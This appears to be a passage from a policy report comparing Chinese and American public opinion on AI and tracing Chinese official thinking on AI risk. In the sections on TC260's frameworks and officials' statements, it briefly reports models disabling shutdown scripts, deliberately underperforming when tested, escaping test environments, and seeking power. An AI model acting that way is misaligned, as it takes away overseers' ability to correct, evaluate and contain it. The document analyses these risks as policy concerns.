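Qian sees the same rush in later crazes for learning English and computer programming, and now in AI. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026, thousands queued outside technology companies' offices to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, and people kept installing it despite official security warnings. Someone in that queue would probably tell a pollster that AI is useful and that they use it often, but an enthusiast with no worries would give the same answers.

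Other evidence supports this reading. Sheehan recounts in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that a Chinese state newspaper described the OpenClaw craze as a sign of people's fear of being "left behind". In The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026), a worried worker says the only way forward is to keep upgrading one's AI skills. This reading would also explain why so many people in China use AI tools they don't always trust.

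Fear does less to explain how people say they feel about AI. In Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026), 79% of Indians were excited about AI and 63% were nervous, and in Thailand the figures were 77% and 61%. People in those countries readily reported both feelings. If fear were behind most Chinese enthusiasm, one would expect more Chinese respondents to say they were nervous than the 40% who did, unless they were reluctant to admit it. Chinese respondents were also about half as likely as Americans to tell Edelman that AI would leave people like them behind. Qian could fairly reply that people who have already taken up AI no longer expect to be left behind.

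The link to the 1990s is harder to establish. In Edelman's survey, Chinese people over 55, who remember the layoffs, trusted AI about as much as those under 35, most of whom don't. This fits Qian's view that the attitude has spread through the whole society, but it would fit equally well if the layoffs had little to do with opinions of AI. Qian also accepts that some of the enthusiasm is genuine, particularly among people who did well out of the market reforms.

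### What censorship conceals

Wang argues that debate about AI in China is quiet more because the state controls it than because people consent. Her clearest example is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University who criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019. When Lao later warned that a national online identification system would expand state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Censors have also removed articles about whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the world, and about the risk that AI would lower the quality of creative work.

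The limits extend beyond AI. In October 2025, The New York Times' *China Punishes 'Excessively Pessimistic' Social Media Users* attributed the punishment of pessimistic users to Beijing's concern that gloom could turn into criticism of the Party. Workers also cannot form independent unions. ChinaTalk notes that when some tried in Shenzhen in 2018, a crackdown followed and people were jailed.

The absence of protest is therefore poor evidence that people are content. Wang's argument casts less doubt on the polling figures, because people don't need a union or a campaign group to answer a survey.

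Censorship could still affect the polls by keeping people from hearing the case against a technology. One example is the social credit system, under which local governments have rewarded and punished citizens according to their "trustworthiness". Almost 80% of citizens support it in surveys, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) attributes much of this support to ignorance of how the state can use the system for repression. In its experiment with 750 college students, support fell when the researchers revealed this use. The original support may have been sincere, in which case a list experiment would not have detected the problem. The same may be true of AI surveillance, though the study did not test opinions of AI in general.

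Wang acknowledges that the state allows people to voice some worries, especially when they present them as a matter of responsible government. State media at first compared opponents of driverless taxis to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines, but softened their tone as the anger persisted. Outsiders can therefore see Chinese anxiety about jobs fairly well, but they know much less about what people think of AI in policing or censorship, which is riskier to criticize.

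### Reasons for real optimism

People's experience of technology can explain much of the optimism, without any hidden motive. Sheehan points out that China's output per person grew 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, and that people moved into much better jobs while technology repeatedly changed their work. The country had no high-speed railway in 2003 and about 50,000 kilometres of it in 2025. The writer Afra Wang, quoted in The Star, describes a grandmother who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now shops on her phone while delivery drones pass overhead. People who have lived through such changes can reasonably expect the next technology to help too.

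AI products in China are also cheap and useful. Most leading Chinese models are free, driverless taxis operate in more than a dozen cities, and medical chatbots help patients avoid long hospital queues. Some parents told reporters that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not permit harmful ones. Their confidence may be misplaced, but it is one reason they are calm.

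Some American complaints about AI also have less basis in China. The United States is building far more AI data centres, which may partly explain why Americans oppose them more. In Guizhou, a Chinese province with many data centres, locals told a student researcher that the centres had "pretty much no impact" on ordinary people. Chinese homeowners also have weaker property rights, so those who object can do little about it.

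The best evidence that fear and censorship don't fully explain China's high approval of AI comes from freer Asian countries. South Korea, Indonesia and India all have competitive elections and independent unions, yet their respondents in the Ipsos survey were nearly as excited about AI as Chinese respondents. Chinese excitement is therefore fairly ordinary for the region.

Low concern about the dangers of AI is less common than high approval. In GlobeScan's survey, young Indians (40%) and Indonesians (39%) were about as likely as young Americans to call the dangers very serious. Japan (12%) and Italy (13%) were as low as China, which shows that low concern can exist without heavy censorship. Japan's figure may be low partly because Japanese respondents tend to avoid extreme answers.

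### How much of the gap survives?

As a rough test based on the list experiments, the table lowers the favourable Chinese answers by 14 points in one case and 28 in another, and leaves the American answers unchanged. Nicholson and Huang found an overstatement of about 14 points for trust in the central government, and 28 points is the largest overstatement they cite from earlier research.

| Measure | Chinese lead over the US, as reported | After a 14-point cut | After a 28-point cut |
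|---|---|---|---|
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos) | 47 points | 33 | 19 |
| AI products make me excited (Ipsos) | 50 points | 36 | 22 |
| Trust AI (Edelman) | 55 points | 41 | 27 |
| Enthusiastic or passionate about growing use of AI (Edelman) | 37 points | 23 | 9 |
| Do not expect people like me to be left behind (Edelman) | 28 points | 14 | 0 |

A 28-point cut is probably too large, because AI products are a much less sensitive subject than the national leadership. But correcting for acquiescence could lower some of the Ipsos figures by about another 13 points. Allowing for both, perhaps 20 to 40 points of the roughly 50-point gap in approval and excitement reflect a real difference between the two publics.

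The difference in worry about work is much less certain. The gap in people's expectations for themselves disappears under the harshest correction, and surveys that ask Chinese people directly about jobs find widespread anxiety. Young people in China seem less alarmed than young Americans about AI's dangers in general, but it is unknown whether they are also less alarmed about catastrophe. A list experiment that included a statement about losing control of AI would be more informative than another survey about products and services.

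## Do the two publics want a race or an agreement?

Most Americans think it matters that the United States leads in AI, but when pollsters make them choose, they usually put safety ahead of speed. Many also favor working with China against the worst dangers, though very few want American companies to share AI research with Chinese ones. Pollsters have rarely asked the Chinese public the same questions.

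### How much Americans care about leading

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 US adults conducted on 22–28 June 2026. Of these, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be "the world's leader" in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Republicans and people who lean Republican were more likely than Democrats to give one of the top two answers (54% to 34%). The gap by age was wider, with 56% of people aged 65 and over giving one of those answers, compared with 26% of those under 30.

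In the same survey, 36% of Americans said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% called the two equal and 33% weren't sure. The strongest publicly available models are in fact American. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put China ahead (43% to 30%) but less likely to care about leading, so believing America is behind does not necessarily make people want to race.

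Other surveys seem to show a stronger wish to win. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 2,000 adults rated the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, and 72% chose 6 or higher, including 37% who chose 10. RAND concluded that the public sees AI as a contest the country must win. That goes too far, because the ratings don't measure what people would give up for that leadership. When AP-NORC asked about several goals for government policy in its October 2026 poll, about 8 in 10 adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

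RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about the United States leading in AI but were no more worried about China leading. It infers that this worry reflects feelings about China in general. If so, support for an agreement on AI may depend as much on trade disputes or Taiwan as on developments in AI.

### Speed against safety

Forced choices are more informative than ratings because people have to give something up. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes one that Gallup ran in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological strength. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) contains several more, from a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. Neither of the choices shown here mentioned foreign rivals, but those reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow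 on AI development* and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* did. The Straits Times article covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll.

| Cautious option | Fast option | Chose caution | Chose speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules | 80% | 9% | Vigers and Lall, 2025 |
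| Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| A careful approach, to manage risks to the US | Rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% | Fox News, December 2025 |
| Ensure AI is developed safely and responsibly | Stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% | 23% | The Straits Times, September 2026 |

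About twice as many people chose speed when the question mentioned rivals, while the share choosing caution hardly changed. Part of the difference may be that fewer people were undecided. More than a tenth were unsure in the first two polls, and almost nobody was unsure in the other two.

All four questions make caution easy to choose. Few people would oppose developing AI "safely and responsibly", and neither question about rivals lists losing America's lead as a consequence of caution. Pollsters who included that consequence got mixed results. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters in an April 2026 Change Research survey still preferred stricter rules. Even among Republicans, more wanted regulation than opposed it. But a September Politico poll, described in *China Fears Drive Polarization On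 AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), found Americans split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The polling firm Public First (2025) also found Americans torn over slowing AI if that would let China take the lead.

The most likely reason for the difference is that Change Research asked about rules and the other two asked about slowing down. A voter can want strict rules and still hope American companies keep their lead, but a slowdown makes it much easier to imagine losing that lead.

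Sponsors also tend to ask questions that suit them. TechNet, which lobbies for technology companies, commissioned a June 2025 poll in which most voters were concerned about China outpacing the United States and preferred national AI rules to state ones, according to RCR Wireless News' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025). A coalition of artists' organisations got a result that suited its cause, with guardrails proving more popular than beating China (Jones, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, 2026). But Gallup and Fox News also found a preference for caution, so that finding doesn't depend on such sponsors.

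Researchers need to show different messages to randomly chosen groups to isolate the effect of mentioning China. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report, describes a survey experiment on messages about a US-Chinese AI arms race. The researchers concluded that anyone warning the public about such a race has to explain the policy trade-offs. The experiment predates ChatGPT, so opinion may well have changed since. A poll by America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned group, found that the prospect of China leading in AI weakened support for restrictions on AI, but people who wanted rapid development were still a minority.

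Many Americans want to slow AI development and stay ahead of China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September 2026. Most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, yet the general preference was to slow AI down without stopping it. In a Change Research survey from March 2025, a majority supported both keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress. Slowing down and staying ahead conflict if the United States slows down alone, but they are compatible if both countries slow down together, an option few pollsters offer.

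### Working with China

One poll that came close had strikingly favourable results. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, and the advocacy group ReThink Media had YouGov survey 1,000 registered voters on 10–14 September 2026. 余, in *民意反差*, a Chinese-language news report, gives these results:

- 79% said that working with China to reduce catastrophic threats from nuclear weapons, AI and bioterrorism served American national security.
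- 85% wanted the United States to manage AI risks responsibly and work with China to reduce them, in preference to advancing AI as fast as possible.
- 34% said the United States should treat China as a rival in AI development. The share was 46% among people aged 65 and over and 15% among those under 30.

About three-quarters of Republicans supported cooperation. However, the option that 85% chose combined cooperation with China and "responsible" management of risk, and some people may have cared only about managing risk.

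Support was lower when questions were worded less favorably, even when China wasn't the partner. Only 55% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey supported coordinating AI standards with allies, and 26% were opposed. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, while six in ten Republicans chose independence. Voters are unlikely to be much keener to work with China than with allies, so the 85% probably greatly overstates support for a real agreement.

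Americans are particularly reluctant to share AI research with China. YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026) asked 1,068 citizens in May whether US companies "should or should not share artificial intelligence research with Chinese companies". 10% said they should, 53% said they should not and 36% weren't sure. For medical research, 39% favoured sharing and 31% opposed it. People can oppose sharing research and still want common limits without contradicting themselves, so a promise by the two countries to warn each other of accidents would probably be easier to defend to American voters than a joint laboratory.

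The best evidence on a binding treaty concerns weapons. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, University of Maryland, 2025) surveyed 1,202 adults after giving them a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side. One argument was that a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire without human control, could give enemies an advantage. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against a ban convincing, but 74% still favoured a treaty with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024. Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%) hardly differed. The result is more reliable than most because respondents had heard the main objection before answering, though they might think differently about limits on civilian frontier AI.

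Fear of China could weaken support for international control. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) used the same RAND survey to study whom Americans would trust to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an institution, more than half picked a multinational partnership or one between government and business. Those most concerned about Chinese leadership were more likely to prefer the US government or private firms.

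Americans' general mood is, for now, moving towards engagement with China. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025), a think tank, found that 53% of Americans favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China in July 2025, while 44% preferred to limit the growth of its power. People's Daily Online's *US think tank survey finds majority of Americans say US should undertake* (2025), a Chinese state media report, notes that this was the first majority for engagement since 2019. The Council found a majority again in 2026, with growing support among Republicans. But in 2025 both parties still put a high priority on keeping America's edge in technology.

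### What Chinese people want

There is very little evidence on whether Chinese people want a race or an agreement. The closest evidence is the 2024 survey of elite students, most of whom doubted that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between the two countries. No published poll seems to have asked a representative Chinese sample whether they would choose speed or safety in AI, or whether they would support a treaty with the United States.

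Surveys on foreign policy are only a rough guide to whether people want an AI race or an agreement. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*, 90% of Chinese respondents and 60% of Americans wanted their country to play an active part in world affairs. The Chinese survey, which the Council ran with the Carter Center between April and June 2025, found nearly universal support for Beijing's efforts to shape global developments. Someone who supports those efforts might want China to win the AI race, or to help write the rules.

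### How opinion reaches policy in the United States

American opinion has the most influence on AI policy when local politicians take the same side. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. Under the moratorium, states that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) notes that the vote matched public opinion, since 58% of Americans in its April poll wanted strict regulation, but doesn't claim that opinion caused the vote. Seventeen Republican governors, who had their own powers to defend, had also opposed the moratorium.

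Two months after the victory, a Republican congressman introduced a temporary version, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). In a poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, 61% of Democratic voters said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who backed such a bill. However, AI investors and executives put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 midterm elections to help candidates friendly to the industry, according to Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (2026).

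Public anger about AI is often about its local effects. Birnbaum reports that 65% of Americans oppose an AI data centre in their own community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a data-centre moratorium, which aims to slow AI development, according to The Washington Times. If it passed, the bill would slow development in the United States without binding China. Sanders also held a forum in April on international cooperation against AI's dangers, with Xue Lan of Tsinghua University among the speakers.

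Wang describes another route, lawsuits by parents who allege that chatbots contributed to their children's suicides. Such cases can force a company to change a product, but they cannot produce an agreement with Beijing. Voters who want such an agreement have no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party was better on the issue.

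### How opinion reaches policy in China

In China, officials decide which complaints to act on and face little independent pressure from outside the state. They can still respond quickly. Wang's example is the restrictions on chatbots designed to make users emotionally dependent.

Chinese officials can settle complaints about products and jobs domestically. Online anger is much less likely to lead to a foreign agreement, because few people would blame a lost job on the lack of a treaty. Academics on the government's advisory bodies probably have more influence, and some of them meet foreign counterparts.

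### What this means for how long an agreement would last

In the United States, the main danger to an agreement is a change of president or of public mood. A new president can usually abandon a predecessor's executive agreement, and a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. An agreement would therefore last longer if both parties' voters liked its purpose. Keeping AI under human control is a good candidate for such a purpose. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. People tend to agree with statements like that, but the small gap between the parties is still encouraging. An agreement that voters saw mainly as coordination with foreigners would be more vulnerable to political change, because the parties divide sharply on that.

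China's leaders don't face competitive elections, so they could keep an unpopular commitment for years or quietly drop a popular one. American campaigners, journalists and courts might expose their government's broken promise or make it politically damaging, whereas Chinese citizens have few ways to do the same. An agreement would therefore depend on Beijing continuing to see it as useful, and on Washington being able to tell if Beijing stopped complying.

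## What do Chinese leaders and their advisers fear from AI?

China's leaders first feared AI as a way of spreading information they could not control, and they still do. Since 2023 they have publicly named other dangers, including weapons, lost jobs and AI systems that escape human control. They are at least as worried about falling behind the United States, which limits how much they will slow AI development to reduce the other dangers. The leadership debates these fears in private, so outsiders have to rely on speeches, standards and what advisers tell them.

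### From content control to wider dangers

For years, senior officials promised to keep AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) infers from the context that they meant national security and Chinese control over the technology, rather than AI systems that misbehave. China's first two AI regulations, which began to appear in late 2021, covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. They required companies to assess the safety of their algorithms, mainly to stop politically sensitive content from spreading. Public anger helped prompt these rules. Online arguments over face-swapping apps first drew the Party's attention to deepfakes, and Sheehan traces the rules on algorithms partly to a magazine story that went viral.

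Scientists worried about extreme dangers before politicians did. In 2021 Wen Gao, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Gao and his colleagues argued that such a system might keep improving itself until it far surpassed human abilities, and that the result would be catastrophic unless people developed countermeasures. Western researchers had long debated the same argument. The paper matters because, as of 2024, Gao was the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders.

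After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, began to speak about AI's risks more often and more urgently. In an October 2023 paper, he and the policy scholar Xue Lan joined Western scientists in warning of human extinction and asking big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. That month, Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control. An expert committee at the science ministry had used nearly the same words two years earlier.

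The Party leadership's July 2024 call for a system to oversee AI safety went further, but official commentaries on it emphasized different issues. One explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. An article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models.

Two months later TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, was more explicit. In the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, the committee said it could not rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, The Standard reports. China Media Project (2024) noted that this was one of many risks the framework listed.

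### What Framework 2.0 added

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre published the second version in September 2025. Alibaba and Huawei were among the companies that helped write it. It covers nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer regard its treatment of open-weight models, weapons, loss of control and labour as the main advances.

The Chinese government has generally supported open-weight models, but Framework 2.0 contains the government's first authoritative discussion of their dangers. A flaw in such a model can spread to every product that other developers build on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes. The framework's only remedy, given in a single sentence, is better assessment of how flaws spread, which would do little about criminals.

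TC260 also acknowledged that models pick up knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It feared that terrorists could obtain this knowledge through AI systems that look up documents before answering, and it advised developers to keep sensitive material out of their training data. But keeping a document out of the training data doesn't prevent a model from finding it with a search tool.

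On loss of control, TC260 now described a sudden "leap" in intelligence, after which an AI system might gather resources and seek power. It recommended that humans keep the final say at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, called the framework's focus on extreme risks one of the most important changes. In China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, described the new aim of keeping AI under human control as a "major leap". Wang had made the argument on the internet regulator's website, so it is better evidence of how officials want people to read the framework than of independent opinion.

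Parts of Framework 3.0, which TC260 published in September 2026, come much closer to the worries of American safety researchers than anything in the 2024 version. The framework cites industry reports of models that disabled or altered shutdown scripts to continue a task, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of test environments into real outside systems. TC260 also says that AI has begun to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of this improvement may exceed what humans can foresee and control.

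Framework 3.0 is also more specific about open weights. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and its developer cannot fix every copy. TC260 evidently doesn't think that closing the models would solve the problem, since it also criticizes closed models for having safety mechanisms that outsiders can hardly audit.

### Which parts bind anyone

The framework is voluntary, but TC260 also writes technical standards, some of which become compulsory. Four months after the framework's first version came out, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after the second version, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by how intelligent a system is, what it is used for and at what scale.

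The requirement to label AI-generated content shows how a vague request can become a set of specific rules. It first appeared in a 2021 regulation, but officials hardly enforced it. Regulators then returned to the subject several times, more precisely each time, and by the autumn of 2025 companies had detailed rules to follow. Rules on loss of control could develop the same way, but labelling had the advantage of serving the Party's oldest concern about AI.

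Binding law has moved more slowly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law without creating new legal requirements. New guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly.

Rules for agents are further along, partly because of the craze for the OpenClaw agent in early 2026. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the craze made agent safety a national concern and was likely to speed up standards China was already drafting. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight such standards. The report deals mostly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems, but it also includes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The closest China has come to a binding rule on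 loss of control therefore concerns agents that fail in ordinary use. Similar safeguards might help against a far more capable system, but the drafters mostly had today's products in mind.

### What Xi said about loss of control

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi himself urged his audience to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI would always stay under human control.

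Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, says in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that she knows of no earlier time when Xi specifically mentioned loss of control of AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group observes in the same article that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of a speech or mention it in passing. Xi made it the second of his four main points.

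It is less clear what he meant. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. It distinguished between a machine failing to follow rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to manage it. On that reading, the phrase could cover a faulty robotaxi as well as a rogue superintelligence. Arcesati points to an essay that the Party's main theoretical journal published the day before the speech. The essay suggests a concern with preserving human judgement and power in general. But Xi also spoke of "inherent" risks, which she thinks may indicate that he worries about flaws in the models themselves.

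Most of the speech was about other things. Xi praised open source and said that China's core "smart economy" industries were worth at least a trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion). He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars and celebrated the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led body based in Shanghai. He also objected to "overstretching the national security concept". Fortune (2026) put that remark in the context of the American-led restrictions that keep some advanced technology out of China.

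Other officials have been more concrete. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Later that month the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Better human control over AI would ease Wang's fear but not Chen's, because a model could attack China while obeying its American users.

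Senior Chinese scientists also worry about non-state attackers. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026) reports that Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, another prominent Tsinghua scientist, met Western colleagues in London in April 2026. In a joint statement, the scientists warned that within a year, groups with little technical skill could have some of the hacking abilities that only states have now. The scientists asked countries to defend jointly against AI cyberattacks and the misuse of biology.

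### Development and security together

Chinese policy advisers often repeat a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Leaders who believe this will see a long pause in AI development as dangerous in itself. The official formula is that development and security deserve equal importance, but its practical meaning has changed. Sheehan thinks Xi's circle introduced it around 2014 to give security more weight than it had under earlier leaders. It served the opposite purpose in the 2023 rules on generative AI, loosening a policy that had become too restrictive.

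After ChatGPT left Chinese companies trying to catch up, party leaders decided not to leave AI mainly to the internet regulator, which specialised in controlling content. They made the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, responsible for coordinating policy. The regulator weakened its draft rules and became more helpful to companies. Even so, Chinese firms held back their chatbots for months in 2023 until the rules were ready. Beijing can delay a technology when it thinks the rules are not in place, though AI was less central to its economic plans then than it is now.

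Two national plans now address AI's effect on employment. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the "AI+" plan in August 2025 to spread AI throughout the economy and society. Under it, officials are to assess the risk that new applications pose to jobs and steer innovation towards creating jobs. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, sets out economic and social policy for the rest of the decade. It calls for a comprehensive response to the effects of AI and other new technologies, along with a system for evaluating "high-quality and full employment".

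Officials see no contradiction between promoting AI and preparing for the harm it may do. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a think tank under the industry ministry, compares development to a flywheel that needs safety at its core to keep turning. In Framework 3.0, TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" and the prevention of risk the starting point and the goal, so it is somewhat unclear which comes first. The framework recommends supervised trials in which companies can make mistakes and correct them. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk, in both its statements and its actions. Beijing would probably accept more testing much more readily than a halt to development.

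### Why jobs moved up the list

Sheehan occasionally asks about a dozen Chinese policy experts, who advise on government regulation and company policy, to rank seven AI risks by how much each worries them over the coming decade. In early 2024 they ranked AI's effect on jobs sixth. In early 2026 they ranked it second, just behind misinformation and far ahead of the other five risks. Those five included catastrophic risk, which was getting more space in official documents at the time.

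Sheehan calls the exercise "very unscientific". The group is tiny, he did not choose it at random, and participants may not have given their real views. Misinformation is also a safe answer for people who advise a government preoccupied with content risk. He takes the growing concern about jobs seriously because it matches what he sees in policy documents, state media and conversations with other advisers.

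Many of those advisers trace the change to a dispute in Wuhan in 2024. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had begun expanding its driverless taxi service there. In late June a local taxi company published a letter complaining of falling incomes. Most of it was about ride-hailing apps, but readers focused on the passages about driverless cars, in which the company accused technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. A couple of weeks later a Baidu car hit a jaywalking pedestrian. The pedestrian was not seriously injured, but the dispute over drivers' livelihoods became one of the most discussed subjects on Chinese social media.

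This seems too small an event to change national policy. Someone told Sheehan that taxi drivers had also organised a kind of strike, repeatedly ordering driverless cars and cancelling at the last minute until the system stopped working. He found no record of it online. It may be only a rumour, or censors may have removed the evidence. Organised protest over economic grievances alarms the Party more than almost anything else, so a strike would explain the reaction better than the letter does. Sheehan is fairly confident that the dispute mattered, because several influential advisers told him so independently.

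The timing also mattered because wages and hiring had never fully recovered after the pandemic lockdowns ended in late 2022, and young people especially struggled to find work. Officials had probably expected AI, like earlier technologies, to leave most people better off, but after Wuhan they had a reason to doubt it.

In Framework 1.0, TC260 wrote only that AI was changing "traditional views on employment". About a year later, in Framework 2.0, it predicted a significant fall in demand for traditional labour. A few months after the "AI+" plan, a standards group issued voluntary guidance for companies on assessing how generative AI affects employment. The labour ministry promised further measures in January 2026, but two months later Sheehan had seen nothing concrete.

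State media and labour officials have made the government's intentions clearer. Beijing's labour bureau publicised an arbitrator's ruling against dismissing a worker because of AI. Chinese law lets employers end a contract when circumstances change in ways they could not foresee or control. The argument against applying this to AI is that a company chooses to buy it and so must bear the consequences itself. Sheehan expects this to slow layoffs for a while but doubts that it can protect workers permanently if competitors automate faster.

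Other proposals are weaker. State media recommend retraining and lifelong learning, but the education measures they call a safety net give no money to people who lose their jobs. Xi has warned against the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". Newspapers also tell technology companies and online platforms to stop frightening people about being left behind. Officials are trying to manage the fear of unemployment as well as unemployment itself.

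Chinese officials who negotiate with Washington may share the concern about jobs. Sheehan has heard that He Lifeng, the vice premier who met Bessent in September 2026, became personally worried about AI and employment and commissioned a study on the subject. Sheehan calls this a rumour and has seen no results from the study. Even if the rumour is true, worry about jobs gives China little reason to seek an agreement with the United States, because Beijing can restrict layoffs on its own.

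### Sincere concern or diplomacy?

Some observers think Beijing talks about AI safety because it is worried, while others think it wants status abroad and an argument against export controls. Beijing probably has both motives, and some of the evidence fits either.

The best evidence that these fears are sincere is work that has little use as diplomacy. TC260 released Framework 2.0 at China's annual Cybersecurity Week, an entirely domestic event, rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, where China presented a plan for spreading AI. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for Chinese officials and developers, although the first two versions came with English translations and refer to international cooperation. TC260 released all three versions in September, so the publication of Framework 3.0 shortly before Xi was due to meet Trump was not necessarily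 a diplomatic gesture.

Practical research supports the same conclusion. During the OpenClaw craze, the Beijing AI Safety Institute built a tool to check the agent's security, and other Chinese researchers found and fixed a vulnerability. The state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory has published some of the country's most substantial safety research. This work costs public money, but it doesn't show how much China spends on frontier safety compared with AI development, so spending is weaker evidence than standards are.

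China's new institutions are more ambiguous evidence of what its leaders fear. Its AI safety association debuted at a summit in France and mainly represents the country abroad. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another DigiChina contributor, sees the World AI Cooperation Organization as a bid to compete with the United States over global rules and to attract developing countries to Chinese AI. Membership could bring those countries useful training and some influence over the rules. China would gain a larger market and more support for its positions, whether or not its leaders fear losing control of AI.

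China's treatment of export controls is the clearest sign of a diplomatic motive. TC260 lists them among AI's inherent risks, and Xi put his complaint about national security immediately after his call for human control. By treating American restrictions as a safety problem, Beijing can present almost any demand for chips as a contribution to safety. Its other fears may still be sincere, but American negotiators have good reason to examine what it asks for in return for cooperation.

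Lu's explanation for the change in tone could support either view. Chinese leaders paid little attention to the safety of frontier models while their own lagged behind. Now that Chinese models are close to the American ones, Beijing wants foreign customers to trust them, which gives it an incentive to sound responsible, but it also has more powerful systems to worry about.

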